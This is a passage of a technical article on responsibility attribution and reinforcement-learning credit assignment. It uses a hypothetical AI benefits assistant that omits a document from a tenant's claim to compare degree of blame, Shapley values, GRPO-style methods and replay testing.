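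Exact Shapley values can also be hard to compute. Leave-one-out credit needs one counterfactual per contributor, but an exact Shapley value can need the outcome for every possible group, which means 8 groups for three contributors and over a billion for 30. Some developers use the name for a simpler calculation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, describes its training credit as an approximation of the Shapley value but computes it by removing one agent at a time.

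### Degree of blame

None of these numbers depends on what the actor could have known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which gave each member of the firing squad 1/10, brings that in. The analyst lists the situations the actor considered possible before acting and weights the degree of responsibility in each by its probability:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

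Suppose the assistant's information implied that officers enter the wrong income in one claim in 50, and that a landlord files after half of all refusals. If the landlord does not file, nobody is responsible for a loss. If the landlord files, the assistant's degree of responsibility is 1 when the officer makes no error and 1/2 when the officer makes one. The assistant's degree of blame for leaving out the document is 0.5 × (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2), or about 0.5. It would be the same if this landlord had not filed and the tenant had kept the home. Degree of blame is therefore more useful than the other measures to an overseer who has to judge conduct before the result arrives.

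How blame is divided depends heavily on what information the analyst uses. Chockler and Halpern distinguish what the actor believed beforehand, what it should have believed then, and what it believes after seeing the result, and note that different legal theories have treated each as relevant. An AI agent's trajectory records what was on the screen, which helps establish what the agent believed beforehand.

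Their definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the quality of the alternatives, so the best available action can still carry some blame. In the earlier example, where the portal loses 2 claims in 100 and the post loses 10, the assistant's degree of blame for a lost claim is 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018. Showing that the portal was the right choice requires comparing this with the degree of blame for choosing the post, which is 0.10 × 0.98, or 0.098.

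### Agents that act more than once

In the tenant case, each contributor acts once. Agents usually act many times, and each action may depend on what happened earlier. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the standard definitions of cause go wrong in this setting. The decision processes in the title are a standard model of several agents acting in turn or together, each with only part of the information.

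In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Undoing that act alone would not save the victim, because the assassin would then act at the second chance. The smallest change that saves the victim covers both occasions. The but-for test, applied to sets of actions, therefore identifies the cause of death as the combination of poisoning the water at the first chance and, oddly, *not* poisoning it at the second.

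Triantafyllou and colleagues rule this out with a property they call counterfactual eligibility. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have the same information at that point in the altered scenario as it actually had. In the altered scenario the assassin finds clean water at the second chance, which did not actually happen, so the second action becomes a background condition and only the first poisoning is a cause.

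The other required property, actual cause–witness minimality, addresses a problem with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine, and the assassin sees which and poisons the other. If the analyst holds the assassin's choice fixed, moving the antidote would have saved the victim. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, even though the assassin would have responded to any choice the bodyguard made. The property requires that the cause and the background conditions together contain nothing superfluous. Changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause.

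The Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility can be lower for an agent that would have repeated a harmful action. When an agent takes several actions, the degree becomes *m*/*k*, where *k* counts all the actions in the cause and the background conditions, and *m* counts the agent's own actions in the cause. The analyst uses whichever cause gives the highest figure. An assassin who would have tried only once has degree 1, but one who would have tried again has degree 1/2 for the same death, because the second attempt adds to *k*. A software agent that retries a harmful step whenever it fails would also get a lower degree. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by leaving an agent's own background actions out of *k*.

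The researchers used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to see how often these problems arise. Two agents play against two opponents, and all four follow simple fixed rules. In each round the players bid cards for a prize card, and the team with the higher total takes it. The team with the most points at the end wins. For each hand size from four to eight cards, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win, 250 in all, and searched for the causes of each failure.

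Even in a simple five-card game that ended 0–0, an analysis found 19 combinations of causes and conditions under which the agents would have won. As the analysis counted more of this information, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other.

In the six-card games, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In most of those games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counted at least two of the 12 as part of a cause in violation of counterfactual eligibility, and the but-for test counted at least three. Correcting for violations of the two properties changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the attribution method. The total can exceed 100 per cent because it adds the changes for both agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the largest changes in any game, so they show how wrong an attribution could be but are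 a poor guide to the typical error. The corrections matter only to someone who accepts the two properties, although the assassin examples give good reasons to accept both.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a faster way to search for each agent's exact degree of responsibility. An exhaustive search of one ten-card game of euchre could take more than 10 billion steps, and the faster method found the exact degrees within about 420,000. But this result assumed knowledge of every agent's policy and every chance event, which a reviewer could not get from the record of play alone. When the researchers hid the chance events and had to infer them from the play, they could no longer recover the exact degrees in many games, and unlimited computing would not have helped. For a refusal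 followed by eight months of a landlord's private decisions, missing information is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

### An audit of nine retrieval routes

In some systems, an analyst can try every combination of changes and observe the outcome. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for recommender systems, which choose the items a person sees on a shopping or film site. The system it audits has nine retrieval routes, each a separate program that proposes up to 200 items for a user. A further stage merges the proposals, and a ranking model picks the ten items to display. The audit starts with the question of why a particular film did or did not appear in one user's list.

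The first step is to fix an "accountability contract" that specifies the disputed event, the controls open to question (such as whether a route is on), the owner of each control, the single reference action allowed for each, and the stages that must run again after a change. The contract also sets the Chockler–Halpern degree as the rule for judging responsibility.

In one of their cases, a user's top ten did not include *Mary Poppins*. Seven of the nine routes proposed the film, but the ranking model placed it 15th. A route called SimpleX-I2I did not propose it, and switching off that route alone made no difference. The film also stayed out when the researchers switched off three other routes, but it rose to sixth place when they switched off SimpleX-I2I as well. The route had been supporting rival films that took up places among the candidates. At least three other routes must be switched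 off before SimpleX-I2I makes a difference, so its degree of responsibility for the exclusion is 1/4.

The full study covers 258,809 such incidents, drawn from public data on film ratings, beauty products and an online shop. Nine controls give 512 combinations to run for each user. One of the three merging methods tested adds a tenth control, which doubles the number to 1,024. Between 4.24 and 16.24 per cent of incidents had at least one responsible control, depending on the data and the merging method.

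Removing one control at a time, which amounts to leave-one-out credit, recovered only 0.36 to 7.45 per cent of the responsible pairs of incident and control. In all the other pairs, as in SimpleX-I2I, the effect appeared only after other changes. Less computationally intensive searches did better but still missed some pairs. Trying 128 random combinations for each pair found roughly 71 to 94 per cent.

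The low recovery rate shows how much hidden redundancy there is in a system with overlapping parts. It does not mean that engineers who test one route at a time miss nearly everything important, because they might reasonably ignore many of the links, which are weak. The average degree of responsibility among responsible pairs was between 0.153 and 0.272, and a degree of 0.25 means that a route matters only once three others are off.

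Shapley values were a poor substitute for degrees of responsibility when the dispute was about a missing item. Li, Luo and colleagues calculated them from the same outcomes, and the two measures correlated closely across all controls. But among exclusions that had a responsible control, the control with the highest Shapley value was responsible in only 25 to 61 per cent of cases. The Shapley value counts a control's effect in every combination, including those in which other changes have already brought the missing item into the list, and effects in those combinations are not evidence about why the item was actually missing.

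Small design choices also changed which routes were held responsible. Switching between merging methods rarely changed whether the item appeared (at most 2.39 per cent of incidents). But among items that stayed out under both methods, the sets of responsible routes differed by 21 to 54 per cent on a standard measure of how little two sets overlap.

The audit found nobody responsible for 89.80 to 97.56 per cent of exclusions, because no permitted combination of switched-off controls brought the item into the list. This is partly because the contract allowed the researchers to switch controls off but not to add a missing item or alter the ranking model. A platform that wrote its own contract could clear itself of blame by leaving out the controls most likely to be at fault.

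The calculations are reliable. A second, independently written program reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes. This was possible because every stage was software that always gives the same output for the same input, and because the audit stopped at the displayed list and did not try to trace what a user did after seeing it. The researchers built the system from a published design and assigned owners to its parts themselves, since public data do not record any.

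Their rule also depends only on outcomes and does not model how each one came about. If the assistant, the officer and the landlord were the only controls in the tenant case, the rule would give the officer a degree of 1/2 even if nobody at the office had looked at the income figure.

### Fair shares and good incentives

A fair division of credit can still give people, or agents in training, too little reason to act well. Suppose two colleagues split their team's output equally. One of them could add 10 units to the output by making an effort that is as bad for that person as losing 6 units. The team would gain 4 units overall, but the person who made the effort would get back only 5 and so lose 1.

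Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studied teams whose members can free-ride on one another's work, and showed that the problem is not limited to equal splits. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the central theorem. If pay depends only on the team's total output, and the members divide all of that output among themselves, no sharing rule can sustain the best level of effort, because at least one member would gain by doing less.

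In the proof, one member of a team of *n* slacks a little, and output falls by a small amount ε. Nobody can tell who slacked, so to deter everyone, the rule has to cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by slacking. At the best level of effort, that saving is almost exactly ε for every member, so total pay has to fall by about *n*ε. But the members share exactly what the team produces, so their total pay falls by only ε.

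Holmström's solution is to bring in someone outside the team, so that the members' pay no longer has to add up to exactly what they produce. In Border's simple scheme, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise. If two people can each add 10 at a cost of 6, a bonus of 7 each for reaching 20 makes it worthwhile for both to work, provided each expects the other to. The remaining 6 goes to the outsider. The scheme assumes effort alone determines output. If the outcome also depends on someone like the landlord, every member may do their part and the team may still miss the target.

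The Shapley value uses more information than the team's total, so Holmström's theorem does not apply to it directly. In the example of the equal split, it would give the full 10 to the person who made the effort, because the effort adds 10 whatever the colleague does. It fails when contributions depend on one another. Suppose a project is worth 10 only if both people work on it, and working costs one of them 6 and the other 1. The project is worth doing because the total cost is 7, but the Shapley value gives each person 5, so the one facing a cost of 6 refuses.

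Something similar happens to the assistant. Suppose for simplicity that every refusal leads to an eviction, and that officers make an error in one claim in 50. Leaving out the document then causes an additional eviction in 98 of every 100 claims. The assistant's average Shapley share is only about 0.49, because in most cases the assistant and the landlord split the blame equally. An agent that learned from this penalty would treat the omission as half as harmful as it is. The average leave-one-out penalty is 0.98, which matches the harm the omission causes.

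Triantafyllou and colleagues showed in 2021 that the conflict is general. They studied blame for how far a team's average result falls short of the best it could have achieved. Their performance monotonicity requirement says that an agent should not get more blame for switching to a policy that improves the team's result while the others keep their policies. They proved that no rule can meet this requirement together with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents who make no difference.

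In one study, two agents steered one figure across a grid. One agent chose the moves, sometimes badly, and the other could override them but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent does best by planning around its partner's actual mistakes, but it did not get the least blame for doing so under the Shapley value. Half of its blame comes from a comparison in which the partner already plays as well as possible, which makes overrides that were sensible with a poor partner look wasteful. The method in the study closest to leave-one-out credit measures how much one agent could improve the result by itself. It gave the right incentive here, but in a test with four agents it assigned too much total blame when any one of them could have fixed the problem, and none when two had to change together.

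*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a proposal for training teams of language models, states that dividing a reward by Shapley value prevents free-riding. This division gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything, but an agent may still not gain from doing what is best for the team, as the example of the two-person project shows.

Leave-one-out pay has that property by construction. More generally, according to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, an agent's interests match the team's if its reward is the team's result minus any quantity that its own action cannot affect. Any change in its action that raises its reward then raises the team's result by the same amount. In the two-person project, each person would get 10 − 0 = 10, and both would work. But this pays out 20 for a project worth 10, so somebody outside has to cover the difference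 or charge each person a fee that does not depend on what they do.

Whoever sets the rewards also has to know what each agent did and what the result would have been had that agent taken the reference action. Finding that result takes one extra simulator run per agent or, if there is no simulator, a reliable estimate of how everyone else would have responded. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) instead sets the agent's action and everything it later affected to zero, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. This removes the need to predict anyone's response, but the analyst has to know which later events the action affected.

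Some of that knowledge may have to come from the contributors, who have a stake in the answer. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) looked for pay rules that would lead a firm's unit managers to report accurately as well as decide well. For the tenant's claim, the developer would need to know how often officers make errors and how landlords respond to a refusal. Records of many past claims could supply the averages, which are enough for training.

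## How reinforcement learning spreads a late reward over earlier actions

Reinforcement learning gets its averages by having an agent attempt a task many times. After each batch of attempts, the training program makes some actions more likely and others less likely. It multiplies each adjustment by a number, the action's credit, which different methods compute in different ways.

### Returns, baselines and advantages

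The simplest method, REINFORCE, uses the return of the whole run as the credit for every action in it. Zhang writes the rule as

∇*J* = E[ Σ*ₜ* *R* ∇ log π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) ]

Here *J* is the expected return, *R* is the return of one run, and π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) is the probability that the policy picks action *aₜ* in situation *sₜ*. ∇ is a direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes the action more likely. The sum covers the steps of a run, and E averages over runs. If a run earns a return of 1, training reinforces every action in it, including pointless ones. The alternatives to a pointless action appear in successful runs just as often, so the adjustments eventually cancel out, but this can take a great many runs.

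An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so most methods count only later ones. They also discount each reward according to how many steps after the action it arrives. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 61 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps about 0.7 per cent. Steps need not be days, so the discount over a given period depends on the length of a step. If the eight months between the tenant's claim and the eviction are treated as 240 daily steps, the eviction keeps about 9 per cent of its weight, but if they are treated as a single step, it keeps 99 per cent.

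A bigger improvement is to subtract a baseline. Let *V*(*s*) be the average return from situation *s* onwards under the current policy, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the average return after taking action *a* there. The advantage of the action is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Subtracting *V* reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning, because *V* is the same for every action available in that situation.

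Suppose the assistant attaches the required document in only one claim in ten, and an approval counts as 1. Officers make an error in one claim in 50, so a complete claim succeeds 98 per cent of the time and an incomplete one never does. *V* is then 0.098. Attaching the document has an advantage of 0.882, and leaving it out has an advantage of −0.098. Although the omission's advantage is small, training still pushes the assistant strongly towards attaching the document, because the rare complete claim receives so much credit. The gap between the two advantages is 0.98 whatever baseline the developer subtracts.

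In practice *Q* is unknown, so the training program uses the return that actually occurred. When the assistant attaches the document and the officer then enters the wrong income, the act of attaching it gets −0.098 for a refusal it did not help cause, and only further runs correct this error.

### Temporal differences

Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end of a run. A second model, called a critic, learns to estimate *V*, and every step produces an error:

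δ*ₜ* = *rₜ* + γ*V*(*sₜ₊₁*) − *V*(*sₜ*)

The error is positive if prospects look better after the step than before it. Once a critic has learned that incomplete claims fail, its estimate drops as soon as the assistant sends one, so the omission is blamed eight months before the eviction. But the critic can learn this only from earlier claims whose outcomes it was trained on.

The basic version is also slow to pass credit back to earlier actions. Li and colleagues give the example of a task whose only reward comes at the end, with a table of values that all start at zero. The first run changes only the last value before the reward, the second run can change the one before that, and so on. A task with 100 steps therefore needs about 100 runs before the first action gets any credit.

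Generalized advantage estimation combines the errors from several steps:

*Âₜ* = δ*ₜ* + γλδ*ₜ₊₁* + (γλ)²δ*ₜ₊₂* + …

The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At 0, the credit depends entirely on the critic's estimate for the next situation, so any error in that estimate becomes an error in the credit. At 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the actual discounted return minus *V*(*sₜ*), which is noisier but relies less on the critic. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for training language models, uses this method to estimate credit. Zhang describes accurate critics for such models as notoriously difficult to train because they have to evaluate texts thousands of words long.

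### Working backwards from the result

RUDDER, a method from 2019, trains a model to predict the total return from the part of the run seen so far. Each step's credit is the change in that prediction:

*cₜ* = *R̂*(*s*₀, …, *sₜ*) − *R̂*(*s*₀, …, *sₜ₋₁*)

Suppose the prediction model was trained on many claims, half of them incomplete, and that landlords file after half of all refusals. Losing a home counts as a penalty of 1. The model first predicts a penalty of about 0.26. When the assistant leaves out the document, the prediction rises to 0.5. The officer's error doesn't change the prediction, because the claim was going to fail anyway. When the landlord files, the prediction rises to 1.

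The omission therefore gets about 0.24, the officer's error gets 0, and the filing gets 0.5. If the officer had acted first, the officer would have received the blame and the assistant none. The filing also creates a problem for training, because RUDDER assigns credit to steps. If the assistant happened to be answering the tenant's email that day, its reply would get half the blame for the eviction. Li and colleagues make the same general criticism of methods that learn to redistribute rewards this way, which is that they mix the effects of the agent's actions with those of chance.

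Hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, starts from the result and asks how common the action was among runs that ended that way. The ratio is

*h*(*a* | *s*, outcome) / π(*a* | *s*)

where *h* is the probability that the agent took the action, given how things turned out. For the careless assistant, every approved claim had the document, although only one claim in ten does overall, so attaching it has a ratio of 10 for approvals. Multiplying that by the average return of 0.098 gives 0.98, the true value of attaching it. Leaving it out has a ratio of only about 1.11 for refusals, since nearly all of this assistant's claims are incomplete anyway.

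The answer depends on what counts as the outcome. If the final situation looks the same whichever route the agent took, the ratio gives little information about the route. Two later methods address this. COCOA (2023) uses the reward itself, or a summary of it, as the outcome and measures how much the action raised its probability. Counterfactual credit assignment (2021) subtracts a baseline, which is the return expected given the agent's luck. It sets the baseline using a learned summary of later events that carries no information about the action. If that summary showed that the officer would make an error, the expected return would be 0, and an assistant that had attached the document would get no blame for the refusal.

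Li and colleagues point out that both methods, despite having "counterfactual" in their names, reweight recorded outcomes and do not work out what would have happened on a particular occasion.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li and colleagues try to work that out by treating the actions in a run as the contributors and dividing the return among them by Shapley value. They estimate the shares as follows.

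1. The agent completes a run of *T* actions with return *Y*.
2. The program picks a random set *z* of those actions to replace. The replacements come from a baseline policy, which supplies the reference actions. During training this is the agent's own current policy.
3. A simulator runs the task again. While the situation and action match the record, it reuses the recorded result. Where they differ, it draws a new result, and the agent chooses its next action afresh unless the rerun has come back to the recorded situation.
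4. The program subtracts the rerun's return, *Yᶻ*, from *Y* and uses the difference to update the credit of every action.

The last step is what makes the method affordable. If the rerun replaced *k* actions, each of those gets the weight 1/(*T* × C(*T* − 1, *k* − 1)), and each action left alone gets −1/(*T* × C(*T* − 1, *k*)), where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. With κ*ₜ*(*z*) for the weight of action *t* and *Pr*(*z*) for the chance of picking that set,

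credit of action *t* ≈ average over reruns of [ κ*ₜ*(*z*) / *Pr*(*z*) ] × (*Y* − *Yᶻ*)

So one rerun supplies a term for all *T* actions. The estimate is least noisy when the program usually replaces either very few actions or nearly all of them.

A two-move version of Skill and Luck, the test environment in which a coin toss decides the reward on one of two branches, is enough to show the arithmetic and what the method returns. A win is worth 1, and the agent and the baseline both pick moves at random.

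| Run | Credit of first move | Credit of last move |
|---|---|---|
| Win on the skill branch | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Win on the luck branch | 0.25 | 0 |
| Loss on the luck branch | −0.25 | 0 |

For the skill win, replacing the first move lowers the average return by 0.25, replacing the last lowers it by 0.5, and replacing both also lowers it by 0.5. The last move therefore contributes 0.5 if the program replaces it first and 0.25 if it comes second, an average of 0.375. On the luck branch, the last move correctly gets no credit. The first move gets some credit for a lucky win, because the other branch would have won only half the time, but losses cancel this out over many runs.

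In the full experiment, the agent made up to 100 moves and the researchers added random noise to every reward. Without noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. With noise of standard deviation 3, the new method beat all of them, and both REINFORCE and PPO failed. In another test, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward. The new method solved this task every time, compared with about 58 per cent for REINFORCE and 5 per cent for PPO.

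A third test used a chain of up to 25 steps, each offering a shortcut worth about half the final reward. All the older methods had failed by the time the chain reached 15 steps. The new method kept working, but only when it also replayed its most informative past runs. It needed fewer recorded runs than the older methods, but it used 16 reruns for each one, so it did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

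How much credit each action gets depends on the baseline. In a small maze, an agent takes 13 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. If the baseline is an agent that moves at random, nearly all the steps get similar credit. If the baseline is an agent that walks towards the goal but never uses keys or doors, the steps after the door opens get almost none, because that agent would have taken them too.

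Replacing rewards with credits could in principle teach the agent a different task. The proof that it does not starts from the fact that Shapley values add up to a known total:

Σ*ₜ* credit of action *t* = *Y* − *Y*¹

where *Y*¹ is the return of a rerun in which the baseline replaces every action. The choices in that rerun are fresh draws, so on average *Y*¹ does not depend on which actions the agent took in the recorded run. Subtracting it is like subtracting *V*: it shifts the score without favouring any action. Training on the total credit therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction as training on *Y*, and the same policy comes out best.

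Li and colleagues also state the result for training in which each action's adjustment depends only on its own credit. In this case the match is only approximate. In the two-move game, the winning last move on the skill branch has a credit of 0.375 but an advantage of 0.5. The credit has the right sign, so the agent still learns to make that move, but the adjustment is smaller.

The method also assumes that chance works independently in different situations, so what happened after one action gives no information about the luck the agent would have had after another. This does no harm in training, because one can describe any environment of this kind with independent chance events without changing its best policy, but it can matter a lot when judging a single case. Suppose the assistant had sent the tenant's claim a week earlier and the office had still refused it. The method would treat this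 as a new situation and draw the landlord's response afresh, as if from all landlords, although the record shows that this landlord was the kind who files. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier point, and nobody has one for a benefits office.

### One score for the whole run

Developers of language models often use something much cruder. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the advantage

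*Âᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − average *R* of the group

If two runs in a group of eight succeed and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Many versions also divide these figures by the spread of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word the model wrote) in a run gets that run's figure. If all eight runs fail, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

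This works reasonably well for a mathematics problem that the model answers in one response. It works less well as the number of turns grows (a turn is one response by the model and the environment's reply). In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a wrong move at turn 3 makes such a task fail, dozens of sound moves after it get the same penalty. Similarly, choosing the right tool gets no more credit than neat formatting.

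Zhang roughly estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. One group of researchers found that agents trained this way began repeating themselves. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on long tasks. They find that in both training and testing, a single score at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by scoring the steps.

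Zhang's survey counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training, published between January 2024 and July 2026. They score different units (a token, a passage of reasoning, a turn or a whole agent) and score them in different ways. VinePPO has the model finish the answer several times from an intermediate point and averages the results. SPRO removes a step and measures how far the chance of a correct answer falls. SCAR computes approximate Shapley values for passages of reasoning. Process reward models learn to score each step directly, but if training adds up the scores, a model can offset one error with many safe steps. PURE guards against this by using the lowest later score instead of the sum.

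### Credit for single turns

Several methods from 2026 keep the GRPO score and add a correction for each turn. Researchers usually test them on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. They often compare these methods with GiGPO, a 2025 method that finds steps in different runs where the agent saw the same thing and compares what followed.

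HCAPO is a version of hindsight credit that uses the language model to score its own actions. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the model the successful ending and measure the likelihood it then assigns to each action it took. They divide that likelihood by the average for the run, limit the result to a fixed range and multiply it by the discounted return. In successful runs, they drop any negative correction to avoid punishing steps that may have helped.

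With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 77.6 per cent under GRPO to 91.4 per cent, and the scoring took only 8.3 per cent of training time. GiGPO, the best existing method, reached 90.8 per cent, so the gain over it was only 0.6 percentage points.

An action can look likely in hindsight only because it was always likely. To correct for this, *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) measures the likelihood of each action with and without the ending in view, and weights the action's return by the ratio. It then compares the weighted returns of actions that different runs took from the same observed situation. On WebShop, with a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, weighting by the hindsight likelihood alone gave 75.8 per cent success, and the full method gave 79.4 per cent.

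GACA does not use the ending to judge individual actions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a run-level score like GRPO's and a step-level score like GiGPO's, and mixes them according to how surprising each response was:

credit = (1 − λ*ₜ*) × run-level score + λ*ₜ* × step-level score

Here λ*ₜ* is 0.5 + 0.25*cₜ*, capped at 1, and *cₜ* is the response's average surprise per token divided by the average for the run. The idea is that surprising responses mark real decisions, where a finer comparison is worth the extra noise. On ALFWorld, the smaller model had a success rate of 96.9 per cent, against 93.1 per cent for the best fixed mixture. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the steps of each run, success fell to 88.5 per cent, which is good evidence that it matters which steps get which weights. But they trained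 only one model of each size and reported its best checkpoint.

Comparing the gains from one paper to another is risky, as the WebShop results for the larger model show.

| Method | Success on WebShop | GRPO in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| RELACE | 82.3% | 75.0% |
| GACA | 83.6% | 66.1% |

The papers on all three methods copy their GRPO scores from earlier papers. The GRPO score in the RELACE comparison is higher than HCAPO's score, so better-tuned GRPO could erase HCAPO's advantage on this task.

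*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, deals with longer tasks. When the agent's context fills up, it has to summarise its work so far and cite the turns that supplied important evidence. Because the agent could otherwise cite everything, the training program checks its citations against other runs on the same question. Similar turns get extra credit if at least two successful runs and no failed ones cite them, and a heavier penalty if at least two failed runs and no successful ones do. If both kinds of run cite them, they get no bonus.

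On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step research questions, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 per cent with Self-Credit, 41.4 per cent with the best rival method and 33.3 per cent with GRPO. The test has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over the best rival is about five questions. Replacing the cited turns with random ones lowered the score to 38.6 per cent. With a model a quarter of the size, random citations still did about as well as the best rival, so the choice of turns does not explain all of Self-Credit's gain.

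Finer credit can also make an agent perform worse. On GAIA, another research benchmark, Yin and colleagues found that a model trained with GiGPO scored 13.3 per cent, compared with 34.3 per cent for one trained with GRPO and 23.4 per cent for the untrained model.

### Training for emotional support

Household chores and shopping have little in common with a tenant's next eight months. Emotional support comes somewhat closer, because success lies in a change in another person. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, train language models on conversations with simulated users in distress. Each user has three numbers for unmet needs: to feel understood, to feel cared for and to get active help. After every reply, a judge model updates the numbers, and the distance from zero measures how much need is left. The reward for a reply is the drop in that distance:

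*rₜ* = distance before the reply − distance after it

Suppose the distance goes from 10 to 8, then up to 9, then down to 4. The three replies receive rewards of 2, −1 and 5. The second reply looks harmful by itself, but its undiscounted return is −1 + 5 = 4. That return would be the same whether the reply raised a painful subject that the user needed to discuss or was a mistake that the third reply repaired.

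MICA compares each return with the returns of other conversations at the same turn, and each immediate reward with all the rewards in the group, then combines the two signals. It cannot match situations as GiGPO does, because two conversations with the same user diverge from the first reply.

A model of 32 billion parameters improved from 68.9 to 84.2 on EMPA, a test of emotional support over many turns. GRPO reached 73.6, and a simpler method that used the same turn-by-turn reward reached 78.3, so the reward and the way of mixing it both seem to have helped. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, the gains were less than 2 points. The gap matters because EMPA also supplied the framework for the training reward. Chen and colleagues warn that if training and testing rest on the same idea of progress, a flaw in that idea will not show up in the results. No real person took part in the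 training, and the reward does not cover anything that happens after the conversation ends.

### Useful credit and true credit

Most of these numbers would be poor evidence in a dispute about causes. GRPO credits a successful run's pointless steps as much as its decisive ones. GACA bases credit on surprise, and Self-Credit bases it on patterns among cited turns. Chakrabarti and Indurthi state that their weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

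The agents still improve, because training only requires adjustments that are in the right direction on average. In Skill and Luck without noise, several older methods learned the task as well as the causal method did, despite misplacing some of the credit. More accurate credit mainly reduces the number of runs an agent needs.

Zhang concludes that a score can be useful in training whatever kind of evidence it is based on, but that nobody should claim more for it than that evidence supports. If a developer's logs show that HCAPO gave the missing document a low weight, a reviewer learns how the model rated that action but very little about why the tenant lost the home.

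### When the outcome takes months

An ALFWorld task ends after at most 50 steps, and the standard WebShop task after at most 15. In GACA's experiment with the smaller model on ALFWorld, training took 300 updates, each of which used 128 runs and took about six minutes. If the outcomes for each update took eight months to arrive, 300 updates would take 200 years. A developer could keep sending claims in the meantime, but the outcomes would then come from a version of the agent that was eight months out of date.

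GRPO also relies on comparing several attempts at the same task, but an assistant cannot file eight versions of one tenant's claim and see which ends in eviction. Comparing eight different tenants is possible, but the group average then reflects their debts and landlords as well as the assistant's work. Methods that match situations across runs have even fewer cases to compare. In RELACE, a situation that occurs only once earns no step-level credit.

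The methods also assume that the environment stays the same. ALFWorld's simulated kitchens follow the same rules throughout training, but over eight months a benefits office may change its forms, rents may rise, and landlords may respond differently to late payments. A critic trained on last year's claims would then give confident estimates based on how the office used to work.

Every formula above uses a recorded reward. WebShop scores each purchase automatically, but the assistant's developer hears about an eviction only if someone reports it. If the recorded reward leaves out the eviction, even a perfect method will divide up the wrong number. Rewarding an early sign such as approval shortens the wait, but works only to the extent that approval predicts who keeps a home. The missing outcomes are also unlikely to be a random sample. People who have lost their homes may be the hardest to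 reach, in which case an average over the tenants who reply would make the assistant look better than it is.

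## Testing a step by rerunning it

When an agent works entirely in software, a developer can often return to an earlier point in a run and try something else. This method, called replay, is the most direct way to find out whether a step mattered. It has four stages.

1. Restore everything to the way it was just before the step, including the agent's instructions, the messages it had read, and the files and web pages it was using.
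2. Start two branches. In one, the agent repeats its original action. In the other, it takes the reference action.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end many times in each branch, because a language model may choose differently each time.
4. Compare how often each branch ends badly.

Suppose a developer builds a mock copy of the benefits website to find out why the tenant's assistant left out the document. Early in the run, the assistant skimmed a guidance page instead of opening the full list of requirements. The developer reruns the task from that point, 20 times with each choice. The assistant omits the document 14 times after skimming and 4 times after opening the list, so skimming raises the estimated probability of omission by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

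Rerunning the original choice matters too, because the recorded omission was partly bad luck. If the developer compared the alternative only with the recorded run, which failed, skimming would seem to have an effect of 0.8. Even if the developer reruns each choice 20 times, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.27 either way, and halving that takes four times as many runs.

### What a rerun can establish

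According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, the average difference between the replayed branches is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if both branches start from the same restored state, both actions are possible in that state, and the same arrangements govern everything afterwards.

The estimate applies only to the tested action, the reference action and the rerun setup, including which agent continues the run, where the run stops and how it is scored. If the developer stops each rerun when the assistant sends the claim, the estimate measures the action's effect on the claim, not on whether the tenant still has a home eight months later.

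The other result is that a text log alone may not reveal even whether an action helped or harmed. In the proof, a fair coin lands on 1 or 0 before each run and influences the agent, which always takes the matching action, 1 or 0. The coin never appears in the log, and every run succeeds. The log therefore contains equal numbers of the two actions and only successes. At least two different worlds could have produced this log.

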